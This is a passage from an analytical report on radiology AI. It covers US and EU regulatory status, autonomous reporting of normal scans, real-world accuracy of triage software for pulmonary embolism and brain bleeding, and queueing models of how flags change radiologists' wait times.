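Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) agreed that the petition identified real difficulties but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

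Two lists of exemptions that the FDA proposed in 2026 contain no radiology AI. The February list in the Federal Register (2026) includes blood pressure cuffs, some breast pumps, and electronic stethoscopes that contain no algorithm and give no diagnostic output. In May, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions from Premarket Notification* proposed exempting certain clinical toxicology tests.

### Designation, clearance and certification

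The FDA gives Breakthrough Device designation to devices that might diagnose or treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. The company gets more contact with FDA staff during development and priority review when it applies. It still has to submit its evidence, and it cannot sell the product until the FDA authorises it. Companies announce the designation in much the same tone as a clearance, so the two are easy to confuse.

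Three report-drafting systems had FDA breakthrough device designation by the end of 2026. One comes from Cognita, whose models draft reports for Radiology Partners. Aidoc received the designation in June for First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Aidoc is also studying First Read on CT, but the announcement mentions only chest X-rays.

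Harrison.ai followed in November with a Breakthrough designation for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) does not name the types of scan covered, but it states that the software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared it. According to the same announcement, 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the rest are still in development and may yet be authorised, but a hospital would be unwise to plan its staffing around a product that has only the designation.

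A company can use an uncleared device on patients as part of a study, which is how Radiology Partners describes its nearly 8 million AI drafts. An institutional review board must approve the study, and so must the FDA if the device poses a significant risk. The size of the programme therefore shows how widely a company can use an uncleared device under study rules, but it isn't evidence that the FDA has accepted the models.

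| Status | Who grants it | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | FDA | US sale for the intended use | Annalise for brain bleeding |
| Breakthrough designation | FDA | No sale; closer contact and priority review | First Read |
| Investigational use | Review board, and the FDA if the risk is significant | Use in a study, no commercial sale | Radiology Partners' drafting models |
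| European certification | A notified body | Sale in the EU for the intended use | a2z-Drafter |

### Europe: the same class, different autonomy

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts devices in four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. A company needs a certificate from a notified body for any device above class I. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

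In practice, the class of software that looks for brain bleeding depends largely on how the company describes the software's role, although a literal reading of the rules might put all such software in class III. In November 2026, the notified body Scarlet certified a2z-Drafter, which covers CT scans of adults, in class IIb, even though its findings include subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. a2z Radiology AI states that the interpreting physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

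The company also says it tested each of the 182 findings against criteria set in advance, but its announcement does not include the results. For products in this class, European device rules do not require companies to publish a close equivalent of the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so a European hospital may have to ask for the results. The FDA has not cleared a2z-Drafter, and the company's US products are limited to triage.

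The EU's AI Act will add human oversight duties for medical AI that needs a notified body's certificate, which the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override a result and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

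Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output of a medical system. A hospital could in principle meet it with a team that audits samples and can switch the software off. That would be closer to the oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe than to a second reading of each scan. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

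### Final reports on normal X-rays

The best-known case of autonomous reporting is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The software reports chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit announced a class IIb certificate for it in 2022. The same class includes a2z-Drafter, but a physician must check all of that software's output. A hospital therefore can tell little about a device's autonomy from its class and has to read its intended use.

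A second, more recent case is less well documented. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the German company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast-screening exams without a radiologist's review. The certificate reportedly applies in 32 European countries, and a monitoring system called ATMON compares the software's performance with preset accuracy thresholds. Blake names no notified body and gives no results, so the account needs confirmation from the certificate or its issuer.

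Even a valid certificate would only allow Vara to sell the product for this use. Each screening programme decides who reads its mammograms, and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one. Programmes might let software replace one of the two readers long before they let it replace both.

Autonomy is easier to attempt in breast screening and chest X-rays, partly because each exam produces few images. A chest X-ray usually consists of one or two images, and a screening mammogram of four. Breast screening also has one main purpose, to look for signs of cancer, and most of the women who attend are healthy.

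A CT scan can contain hundreds of images and show many organs. To call an abdominal CT normal, the software would have to rule out everything a radiologist might report, and even a list of 182 findings leaves some conditions out. Older patients also rarely have an entirely normal CT, since most have a cyst, a small nodule or worn joints, so software that filed only entirely normal scans might file too few to be worth using.

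A system could instead be limited to one question, such as whether a head CT shows a bleed. But it would not produce a full report, so a radiologist would still have to check the scan for a tumour or a fracture, and would see the bleed anyway.

### The argument over removing the radiologist

The first argument for autonomous reporting is that it would save radiologists time. Reading a normal image takes up their time and usually changes nothing in the patient's care, while abnormal images wait in the queue. Harrison.ai's petition campaign cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company sells AI and so has a commercial interest in that forecast, but long queues are a problem even if the forecast is wrong.

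Radiologists also miss abnormalities, and research cited by Harrison.ai associates longer shifts and higher reading volumes with more errors. Software should therefore be compared with radiologists working at their real workload, including at the end of a shift. If software missed fewer abnormalities than radiologists do on the images it files, continuing to have radiologists read those images would take up their time and reduce accuracy.

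However, autonomous reporting removes the radiologist who would have caught the software's error. If triage software misses a bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan eventually, though the delay may be dangerous. A patient whose tumour is missed by reporting software receives a normal result and may not return even as symptoms develop. The FDA's objection to the exemption petition is stronger here because there is no user to notice an error.

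Harrison.ai's case for lighter testing has the same weakness when applied to autonomous products. The company favours testing the software alone over studies in which radiologists read scans with and without it, partly because clinicians routinely verify the AI's recommendations. If no clinician verifies a report, its accuracy depends entirely on the software.

Unexpected findings are another difficulty. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for pneumonia may also notice a broken rib or a badly placed tube. Software trained to recognise many kinds of abnormalities may catch these too, but testing it only on common ones would not show whether it does.

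### How many clean scans are enough?

The rate that matters is the share of scans filed as normal that in fact contain an important abnormality. Suppose experts check *n* filed scans and find no misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, and misses occur independently, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with it is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

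(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 filed scans are checked and no misses are found, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1%, or one miss per 1,000 filed scans. One miss among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scans with no misses.

Whether a miss rate of 0.1% is good enough depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the software files 6,000 of the exams as normal. If 0.1% of the filed exams showed a cancer, the software would have missed six of the 60 cancers, or one in ten. Filing 6,000 exams at random would miss about 36, so the software would be doing much better than chance, but a screening programme would want to know how many of those six its radiologists would have found.

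A test therefore has to include radiologists' readings of the same images. It also needs a more reliable reference than the original report, which may have missed the same finding. For chest X-rays, that could be an expert panel's reading or a later CT. For mammograms, investigators have to count the cancers that appear before the next screening round, which can take two or three years.

The formula also assumes that the test scans resemble those the software will process later. Three thousand clean scans from one hospital with one make of X-ray machine are weak evidence about a clinic that uses another make. If a fault affects every image from a particular machine, the misses will occur in clusters, and a test that did not include that machine would not detect the fault.

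A clinic can continue the test after installation by having radiologists read a random sample of the images the system has filed. If the system files 60,000 a year, a 5% sample gives 3,000 checks. When an update changes the model, the count of checked images has to start again, even if the regulator approved the change in advance, because the earlier clean scans were filed by an older version.

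## How often are the flags right in routine use?

Companies test triage software on a few hundred selected scans before they sell it, but hospitals use it on tens of thousands of unselected ones. At Emory, about 92% of the flags for suspected pulmonary embolism were correct over two years, and the software missed about one in eight clots. For brain bleeding, the share of correct flags ranged from 65% to 93% in recent studies, but these figures are hard to compare because bleeds were much more common in some samples than in others. There is less evidence on blocked brain arteries and very little on MRI.

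### Two years of PE scans at Emory

Mansuri and colleagues studied scans that Aidoc's two PE products processed between April 2023 and April 2025. The software ran automatically on every eligible scan, and the radiologist saw whether it had flagged the scan. To establish which scans showed a clot, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort the radiologists' final reports into positive, negative and unclear.

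Among the 30,678 scans done for suspected PE, 3,279 (10.7%) showed a clot. The software's sensitivity was 86.8% and its specificity 99.1%, which gives roughly these counts:

| | Clot reported | No clot reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,846 | 236 |
| Not flagged | 433 | 27,163 |

The figure of 236 false flags is based on the unrounded specificity of 99.14%; the rounded specificity would give 247. Across 17 facilities, that is about one false flag every three days, which would have caused little disruption. The AI missed about four scans with clots a week, and an unflagged scan still had a 1 in 64 chance of showing a clot.

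Sensitivity was lower for smaller clots. The software flagged 99.3% of saddle emboli, which are large clots that straddle the point where the main lung artery divides, 91.2% of clots in the main and lobar arteries, 82.3% in the segmental arteries beyond them, and 72.9% in the subsegmental arteries, the smallest branches in the study. Segmental clots were the most common kind and accounted for about 232 of the 433 misses, compared with about 85 for subsegmental clots. Doctors disagree about whether every isolated subsegmental clot needs treatment, but they usually treat segmental clots, so most of the misses were not trivial.

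Speed matters most for patients whose clot is already straining the right side of the heart, because they can deteriorate quickly. The software flagged 95.2% of the clots where the report mentioned definite or possible strain, and 82.2% of the others. It missed about 56 scans with signs of strain, or one every two weeks across the network. It flagged only 65.3% of older clots, though patients with these are less likely to need treatment within the hour.

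Sensitivity was 82.2% for clots found only in the right lung and 70.5% for those found only in the left. The researchers suspect this difference arose because the training data contained too few left-sided clots.

Differences between groups of patients were smaller. Sensitivity was 87.3% in the emergency department and 83.7% in outpatients, and it was 88.5% in White patients and 85.9% in Black patients. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. The lowest sensitivity for any combination of age and setting was 77.1%, in outpatients aged 40 to 65, but this is based on only 83 clots.

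On the 37,191 scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons, the second product flagged 336 of 457 clots (73.5%). Its specificity of 99.8% implies roughly 70 false flags, so about four flags in five were correct even though only 1.2% of the scans showed a clot.

### What the Emory labels can and cannot support

These counts treat the radiologist's report as the truth, and the radiologist could see the flag while writing it. If a flag led the radiologist to a small clot they would otherwise have overlooked, the scan counts as a success for the software. If the software and the radiologist both missed a clot, the scan counts as correctly unflagged. Both effects make the software's sensitivity look better than it was. The counts include only clots that a radiologist eventually reported, so any harm to patients from the 433 the software missed came from delay.

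Mansuri and colleagues argue that this problem does not affect the specificity, since a flag that the radiologist rejected still counts as false. But if a radiologist wrongly accepted a false flag, it would have counted as correct, so the specificity may also be slightly too high.

Errors by the language model that sorted the reports could instead have made the triage software's sensitivity look too low. The researchers checked the model on 200 reports that doctors had also labelled. Leaving out the unclear ones, it recognised every report of a clot but wrongly labelled 8% of the negative reports as positive. Its overall error rate must have been lower, because 8% of some 27,000 negative reports is more than 2,000, and nearly all of those would have appeared as misses by the triage software, which had only 433 apparent misses. Still, if the model misread just one negative report in 200, about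 137 of those 433 were scans without a clot. A check on 500 scans that radiologists had labelled by hand showed the same trends between subgroups, so sensitivity probably does fall with clot size.

Later scans offer a partial check on the incidental clots. In the second group, 1,225 patients had a dedicated PE scan within 30 days. Radiologists had reported a definite or possible clot on the earlier scan in 91 of them, and the dedicated scan confirmed 61. The software had flagged 42 of those 61. Some of the 30 unconfirmed clots may have dissolved with treatment, but some of the original reports were probably wrong.

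The study's largest gap is that the researchers excluded 9,812 of the 40,490 scans done for suspected PE, almost a quarter. In 1,685 cases the report was unclear about whether there was a clot, and in 8,127 the radiologist had described the images as inadequate, most often because the contrast dye was badly timed. The software also ran on these scans, so Emory's radiologists saw flags whose accuracy the main results do not cover.

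### Did the software do worse than in its clearance test?

Mansuri and colleagues report lower sensitivity and higher specificity than in the FDA clearance test. They give the PE product's cleared specificity as 94.0% in the introduction and 90.1% in the discussion. The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces lists a specificity of 94.04% and a sensitivity of 94.86%. The 90.1% probably comes from the summary for the incidental product, also at Innolitics, where it is the specificity on a test set of 159 chest scans.

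Different alert thresholds may explain the gap. The 2022 summary for the PE product shows that Aidoc tested the software at three thresholds, and the FDA file on a retrained version, cleared on 12 July 2024, lists five. The table compares results at some of these thresholds with the Emory result. Its last two columns assume that 10.7% of scans show a clot, as at Emory.

| Test and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots missed per 1,000 scans | False flags per 1,000 scans |
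|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, default | 94.9% | 94.0% | 5.5 | 53 |
| 2022, most sensitive | 98.6% | 85.3% | 1.5 | 132 |
| 2022, strictest | 86.5% | 98.3% | 14.5 | 16 |
| 2024, default | 94.4% | 94.4% | 6.0 | 50 |
| 2024, strictest | 86.0% | 98.3% | 15.0 | 16 |
| Emory, routine use | 86.8% | 99.1% | 14.1 | 8 |

Emory's results are much closer to those for the strictest threshold than to those for the default. Its sensitivity and specificity both fall within the 95% confidence intervals for the strictest threshold in 2022 (81.1% to 90.7% for sensitivity and 96.0% to 99.4% for specificity). The study does not state which threshold Emory used. If it was the strictest, the software performed about as well as in the test, and the apparent decline comes mainly from choosing to accept more misses in return for fewer false flags.

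This explanation fits the changes at Emory, where sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as happens when someone raises the threshold. A model that performs poorly on unfamiliar scans would normally lose both sensitivity and specificity. A 2025 meta-analysis of PE software by Farzaei and colleagues, which Mansuri and colleagues cite, found that both fell when products moved from internal to external testing, sensitivity from 91% to 89% and specificity from 94% to 88%.

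Case mix may also explain some of the difference in sensitivity. The 2022 test used 499 scans from six US sites, about 43% of them with a clot, and the summary does not break the results down by clot size. A test set with more large clots would give a higher sensitivity. But case mix probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Emory's sensitivity would have been 88.3% without any of the 315 subsegmental clots, and it was 89.7% for acute clots alone. Both are below 91.0%, the lower end of the confidence interval for the default threshold.

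Aidoc excluded technically inadequate scans from its test and the Emory researchers did much the same, so scan quality explains less of the gap between their figures than it otherwise would. It matters more when comparing either figure with a radiologist's experience, because radiologists also had to read the inadequate scans, which made up about one in five of Emory's PE scans.

The FDA cleared the retrained version of the software about 15 months after the study period began, and Emory may have installed it before the study ended. On a test set with the same number of scans, sites and clots as in 2022, the new version scored almost the same at the default threshold, so an update alone seems unlikely to explain an eight-point drop.

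The trade-off is even starker for the incidental product. In the clearance test, it had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Aidoc calculated that only 19.5% of the product's flags would be correct if 2.6% of scans showed a clot. If the product had performed this way at Emory, it would have flagged about 74 more clots and raised about 3,600 false flags instead of about 70. Radiologists would have had to check nearly 50 more false flags for each additional clot, so Emory's lower sensitivity may well have been preferable.

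Part of the difference could again come from the types of scan. The clearance test used chest CTs, while Emory's group also included abdominal CTs, which show only the lower part of the lungs.

One hospital's results are a poor guide to another's unless both hospitals know their threshold. Mansuri and colleagues report that sensitivity ranged from 63.0% to 96.8% in earlier studies of Aidoc's pulmonary embolism (PE) product in practice.

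### Brain bleeding: five products, three settings

Khoruzhaya and colleagues compared the three products in Moscow's service with the city's radiologists, who could see the software's results as they worked. Two experts in brain imaging reviewed 3,409 head CTs, of which 1,101 showed a bleed. Together, the products had a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.3%, compared with 98.9% and 99.8% for the radiologists. The software raised 293 false flags, while the radiologists wrongly reported a bleed four times.

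The study had no comparison group of radiologists working without the software, so it cannot show how much the software helped those who used it. It does show that acting on the flags alone would have been unwise.

In the study, the software missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, with no bleed missed by both. The two together might therefore catch nearly every bleed, but the study may have undercounted shared misses. The experts who decided which scans showed a bleed could see both the software's results and the radiologists' reports, so they were more likely to overlook a bleed that neither had mentioned. With only 12 misses by radiologists, the researchers' calculation also allows for up to three shared misses.

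In two other studies, the radiologists who set the reference standard did not see the software's results. Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested the Indian product qER on 682 consecutive head CTs of injured adults at the University Hospital of Poitiers in France. Two radiologists reviewed every scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* compared hStroke with radiologists' reports on 375 patients in Mardin, Turkey, where each reference report usually came from a single reader.

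The last column of the table shows what share of flags would have been correct if every sample had contained the same proportion of bleeds as the one in Poitiers.

| Product and place | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were right | The same if 14.4% had a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsus, Moscow | 48.3% | 97.4% | 75.4% | 79% | 40% |
| NTechMed CT Brain, Moscow | 20.9% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 74% | 65% |
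| Third Opinion, Moscow | 26.4% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 81% | 67% |
| hStroke, Mardin | 62.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 93% | 57% |
| qER, Poitiers | 14.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 65% | 65% |

If prevalence were equal, slightly more of qER's flags than hStroke's would be correct, although hStroke's share is far higher in the published figures. Celsus's share falls the most, to two correct flags in five. The recalculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a different group of patients, which is only roughly true. In Mardin, hStroke detected 94.8% of bleeds in patients with neurological symptoms but 87.1% in injured patients, close to qER's figure for injured patients in Poitiers.

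The three Moscow products also processed different sets of scans, so their rows are not directly comparable. Some of the published counts do not match the published percentages. For NTechMed, the counts give 74%, the figure used in the table, but the paper reports 68.5%.

The Moscow sample also included follow-up scans after brain surgery. The treating team may already know about a bleed on such a scan, in which case a correct flag saves no time. A high share of correct flags can therefore overstate how useful they are for triage.

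False flags for bleeding have fairly predictable causes, because fresh blood appears bright on CT and so do several other things. In Poitiers, calcium deposits caused 16 of the 46 false flags, streaks from dense bone caused 9, tumours caused 7, and normal structures such as large veins caused 6. Image artefacts and calcium were also common causes in Mardin. A hospital with many older patients, who have more calcium deposits, should expect more false flags than average.

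The missed bleeds were mostly small, as with PE. In Moscow, three quarters of the software's misses were subarachnoid haemorrhages. In Mardin, all four missed subdural bleeds were less than 5 mm thick. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon reviewed the 11 misses in Poitiers, and Mabit and colleagues consider only one clinically relevant, a small bleed in an 83-year-old who spent four days under observation and needed no operation. But eleven cases are too few to be very reassuring. A small subarachnoid bleed can be the first sign of a ruptured aneurysm, and a small bleed under the skull can grow.

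The Poitiers study also shows that missing results can lower sensitivity in practice. The researchers excluded 67 adult scans, about 9% of the total, because the PACS contained no AI result for them. If bleeds were as common in these scans as in the rest, the excluded scans would have included about ten bleeds, which the software could not have flagged in the PACS. Counting those as misses lowers sensitivity from 88.8% to about 81%. Studies that exclude failed analyses, as the Moscow and Mardin studies also did, measure the software's accuracy only on the scans it successfully processes.

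### Blocked brain arteries and MRI

In *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2026) caution that sensitivities above 95% for detecting large vessel occlusion (LVO) come from a few highly selected studies and are not typical. They add that researchers rarely publish poor results in this field. One model they review, which combined several neural networks, caught 96.2% of LVOs in a test across several hospitals, with sensitivity ranging from 91% to 98% depending on the scanner's manufacturer.

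Li and colleagues also list lower sensitivity for distal occlusions, which are blockages further along the artery in its smaller branches, among the known weaknesses. A blocked branch can still take away a patient's speech or the use of an arm, but on the image it may look like a short gap in one of many thin vessels, whereas a blocked main trunk makes a large part of the artery disappear.

A product's sensitivity therefore depends on which arteries the test covers. Suppose software catches 95% of blockages in main trunks and 70% in the first branches. If nine in ten test cases are trunk blockages, its overall sensitivity is 92.5%. In a hospital where four in ten blockages are in the first branches, the same software has a sensitivity of 85%. A stroke team comparing two products has to check that both figures refer to the same arteries.

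The available MRI results provide little evidence about triage. One model in the review locates aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain arteries with a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 91.2%. But the scans came from a single centre and one manufacturer's machines, and an aneurysm that has not burst is rarely an emergency.

A larger research effort is under way at the University of Michigan. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) reused existing patient MRI and CT data under rules for secondary use. Such research can establish how accurate a model is, but a hospital would have to measure the model's flags on its own MRI worklist to find out whether they are correct often enough to justify interrupting a radiologist.

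MRI is also harder for the software because one brain exam usually contains several sequences, each of which shows tissue differently, and hospitals choose different sets. A bleed that is bright on one sequence may be dark on another. A model trained on one hospital's usual sequences may receive an incomplete or unfamiliar set elsewhere, so a result from one centre is weaker evidence of performance elsewhere for MRI than for plain head CT.

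### How false flags add up

Aidoc's abdominal product, with 11 new findings at a mean specificity of 98%, would wrongly flag about 20% of normal scans if its errors were independent. For any product that checks *k* findings with specificity *s* each, the corresponding share is:

1 − *s*ᵏ

The share rises quickly with the number of findings:

| Findings checked | 98% specificity each | 99% each | 99.5% each |
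|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 11 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 26 | 41% | 23% | 12% |

How much the errors overlap depends on which findings the device looks for. A 2026 FDA clearance letter to Aidoc covers one device that looks for air around the lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. A blurred scan might cause several false flags at once, which would concentrate them on fewer scans. But whatever makes a shoulder look broken is unlikely to make an aorta look enlarged, so many of the errors would probably fall on different scans.

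A larger share of flags are false when the finding is rare, and most are false even at 98% specificity. Most flags from Emory's product for incidental clots were correct only because its specificity was very high.

Aidoc's claim of roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition products is hard to reconcile with these numbers, at least if it refers to each finding separately. The new product raises 20 false flags per 1,000 scans for each finding, so the best single-condition products would have to raise about 200, a specificity of 80%. Aidoc's own single-condition product for PE raised about 60 per 1,000 in its 2022 clearance test, which is three times the new product's rate, and about 9 at Emory, which is less than half that rate.

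This does not refute the claim, since PE is not one of the 11 findings in the new product, and Aidoc may have counted alerts differently. A hospital would need to know which products Aidoc compared, at which thresholds and on which scans.

The number of false flags per day is easier to judge than these percentages. Suppose a hospital scans 60 injured heads, 30 patients with suspected PE and 100 abdomens a day. At the rates from Poitiers and Emory, the head software would raise about four false flags a day and the PE software about one every four days. Abdominal software that checks for 11 findings, with 98% specificity for each, would raise about 22 a day. Most of the false flags would therefore come from the abdominal software, because it checks each scan for so many findings.

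Aidoc's PE summary at Innolitics describes a partial remedy in which each user can filter notifications by condition, so that a chest radiologist doesn't receive alerts about brain bleeding. This reduces interruptions for each person, but the filtered alerts will be seen only if someone else on the shift has left them switched on.

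## Do the alerts shorten waits and help patients?

Triage software shortens the wait for a flagged scan mainly when the queue is long. For emergency scans, measured reductions in turnaround time range from zero to 22 minutes. Alerts sent straight to a stroke team have a better record, and in one randomised trial they brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. Nobody has shown convincingly that patients recover better as a result, partly because the studies were too small to detect an improvement.

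### A queue with one radiologist

Suppose scans arrive at random, five an hour on average, and one radiologist reads them in the order they arrive. A reading takes 10 minutes on average, but the times follow an exponential distribution, in which short readings are common and a few are very long. The radiologist is busy for an average of 50 minutes an hour, yet scans wait an average of 50 minutes before they are read. This happens because scans sometimes arrive in bunches, some take half an hour to read, and the radiologist can't use idle time to read scans that haven't arrived yet.

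Now suppose software flags 10% of the scans, and the radiologist reads those first, after finishing the scan in hand. A flagged scan waits for the rest of that reading and for any flagged scans ahead of it. The radiologist is busy five sixths of the time, and a reading in progress has 10 minutes left on average, because with exponential times the minutes already spent give no clue to how many remain. The mean remaining time is therefore *R* = 5/6 × 10 ≈ 8.3 minutes. If *ρ* is the share of the radiologist's time that all scans take up (0.833) and *f* is the share that flagged scans take up (0.083), the mean waits are:

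flagged scans: *R* ÷ (1 − *f*) ≈ 9 minutes

unflagged scans: *R* ÷ [(1 − *f*)(1 − *ρ*)] ≈ 55 minutes

The average wait across all scans is still 50 minutes. The software doesn't give radiologists more time to read scans, so every minute saved for a flagged scan is added to the waits of the scans it overtakes. An emergency the software misses waits about 5 minutes longer than it would have without the software, and about 45 minutes longer than an emergency it catches.

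This is worthwhile for emergency patients as a group. If the software flags nine in ten of them, their mean wait falls from 50 minutes to about 14. The nine flagged patients each wait 41 minutes less, but the one it misses waits 5 minutes longer.

The gain depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is:

| Scans per hour | Radiologist busy | Mean wait, order of arrival | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
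|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5 min | 3 min | 5 min |
| 4 | 67% | 20 min | 7 min | 21 min |
| 5 | 83% | 50 min | 9 min | 55 min |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 min | 10 min | 121 min |

When scans arrive at two an hour, the radiologist is free to read two-thirds of them immediately, so a flagged scan usually has no queue to skip and the flag saves less than two minutes. The saving rises to 100 minutes when scans arrive at 5.5 an hour.

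A second radiologist would shorten waits more than the software's flags do. At five scans an hour, the mean wait would fall from 50 minutes to about 2 for every scan, including the emergencies that the software misses. Radiologists are expensive and scarce, so the software can still be useful, but its benefit should be largest where staffing is thinnest, and hiring another radiologist could remove most of it.

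The waits also depend on how many scans the software flags. If it flagged 40% of them, as a product that checks for 26 findings might, flagged scans would wait about 12 minutes and the rest about 75. An emergency the software missed would then wait 25 minutes longer than it would without the software.

Radiologists can also interrupt the scan they are reading as soon as another is flagged. In the example, this cuts the wait for flagged scans from 9 minutes to about 1, and the other scans are finished only about a minute later on average. This optimistically assumes that a radiologist can return to a half-read scan without losing time or overlooking something.

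### Emergencies without a product

A hospital's unflagged scans include emergencies that none of its products are designed to detect. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the queueing model to cover these emergencies. All four researchers work at the FDA, which had by then cleared more than 87 triage products.

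In one of their scenarios, a single radiologist reads brain scans. Some patients have an LVO, some a subdural bleed and some a subarachnoid bleed. The hospital has software for the first two conditions but not the third. The researchers gave each product the average accuracy of 12 cleared products of its kind and set every mean reading time to 30 minutes.

With the radiologist busy 80% of the time, the mean wait without software is 120 minutes. Their formulas for a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting the next give these waits with both products running, if all flagged scans share one priority level:

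| Condition | Software for it | Mean wait with both products |
|---|---|---|
| LVO | Yes | about 38 min |
| Subdural bleed | Yes | about 37 min |
| Subarachnoid bleed | No | about 140 min |

Patients with a subarachnoid bleed wait about 20 minutes longer when a hospital uses software that flags subdural bleeds. The delay would be longer if the software made no mistakes, since it wrongly flags a few of these patients and moves them up the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues found that with enough false flags, patients with subarachnoid bleeds wait less than they would without the software, at the expense of patients with subdural bleeds.

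The scenario is artificial, because most bleeding software also looks for subarachnoid blood. But three quarters of the bleeds that the software missed in Moscow were subarachnoid, and in a reordered queue those patients would be in the same situation as those in the scenario. The model also needs to be checked against real worklists. Mastrianni and colleagues couldn't do this, because they would have needed to know every condition on the list and when each scan arrived and was opened.

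The alert threshold also affects waits. With only the LVO software running, LVO patients save the most time when about 20% of scans without an LVO are falsely flagged. At that setting, patients with subdural bleeds are delayed by less than 15 minutes on average. Lowering the threshold further makes both groups wait longer, and the delay for subdural bleeds rises towards 50 minutes. A hospital that lowers the threshold as a precaution may therefore delay care for LVO patients.

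Reading flagged LVOs before flagged bleeds slightly shortens the wait for LVO patients but lengthens it for patients with flagged bleeds. It barely changes the wait for patients whose condition has no detection software, because their scans are read after the flagged ones either way.

### Children in an adult queue

Children are the largest group that software designed for adults does not cover. Sammer (2022) reported in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* that the FDA had cleared no triage product for children, and she made the same point in a March 2026 interview. In the one-radiologist example, an adult whose bleed the software flags waits 9 minutes, while a child with the same bleed waits 55, longer than before the hospital installed the software.

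In a memo on triage software, the American College of Radiology (ACR) tells health systems that treat both adults and children to expect such delays and recommends warning users immediately. It estimates that 75% of children's imaging has taken place in these systems. That is consistent with ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022), which reports that just over a quarter of children's CT scans are done at children's hospitals. Neither document measures the delay. The warning is based on how queues work, and the effect would be very small in a quiet department.

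Sammer also describes at least a couple of instances in which staff saw no flag on a child's scan and assumed the software had found nothing, when it had never run on the scan. She presents these cases as anecdotes, but the mistake is easy to make when a worklist shows "no finding" and "not analysed" in the same way.

Hospitals could also run the adult software on children, but the ACR memo gives reasons to doubt that it would work, including differences in head size and brain structure. For example, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer lining usually comes with a skull fracture in adults but not in children.

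The first large test was more encouraging than the memo. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of Aidoc's bleeding software on 1,996 head CTs of children aged 6 to 17. Sensitivity was 94.2%, specificity was 94.7%, and 62.5% of the flags were correct, all within the range of results for adults. Co-author Jerome Avondo works for Aidoc, and the software is still cleared only for adults.

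If hospitals extended the software to children aged six and over, younger children's scans would wait behind flagged ones. Sammer, who took part in the study, raised this problem in the same interview. A department can avoid it without any AI by giving every young child's emergency head CT the same priority as a flagged scan. It can also compare children's turnaround times before and after the software goes live, as she advised in 2022.

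### Turnaround in Chicago

Thompson and colleagues tested the queueing argument on four years of scans from the University of Chicago, which installed Aidoc's PE software partway through. During working hours, the mean turnaround time for PE-positive scans fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes after installation, a reduction of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays, the mean fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

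A typical patient gained less than the mean suggests. The median time during working hours fell by 13 minutes, from 35.4 to 22.4. The slowest 2.5% of scans took more than seven hours before the software was introduced and more than three hours and twenty minutes with it. The flags seem to have helped most with scans that would otherwise have waited near the bottom of the list for half a day, and those may be the delays most worth preventing.

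The researchers then ran their queueing model, QuCAD, with the hospital's own figures. Residents took about 12 minutes to read a scan with PE and about 6 minutes on average to read other exams. During working hours, with three radiologists on duty and a new exam every 2.17 minutes, the radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time, compared with about 64% outside working hours. QuCAD predicted time savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them, both within the confidence intervals of the measured savings.

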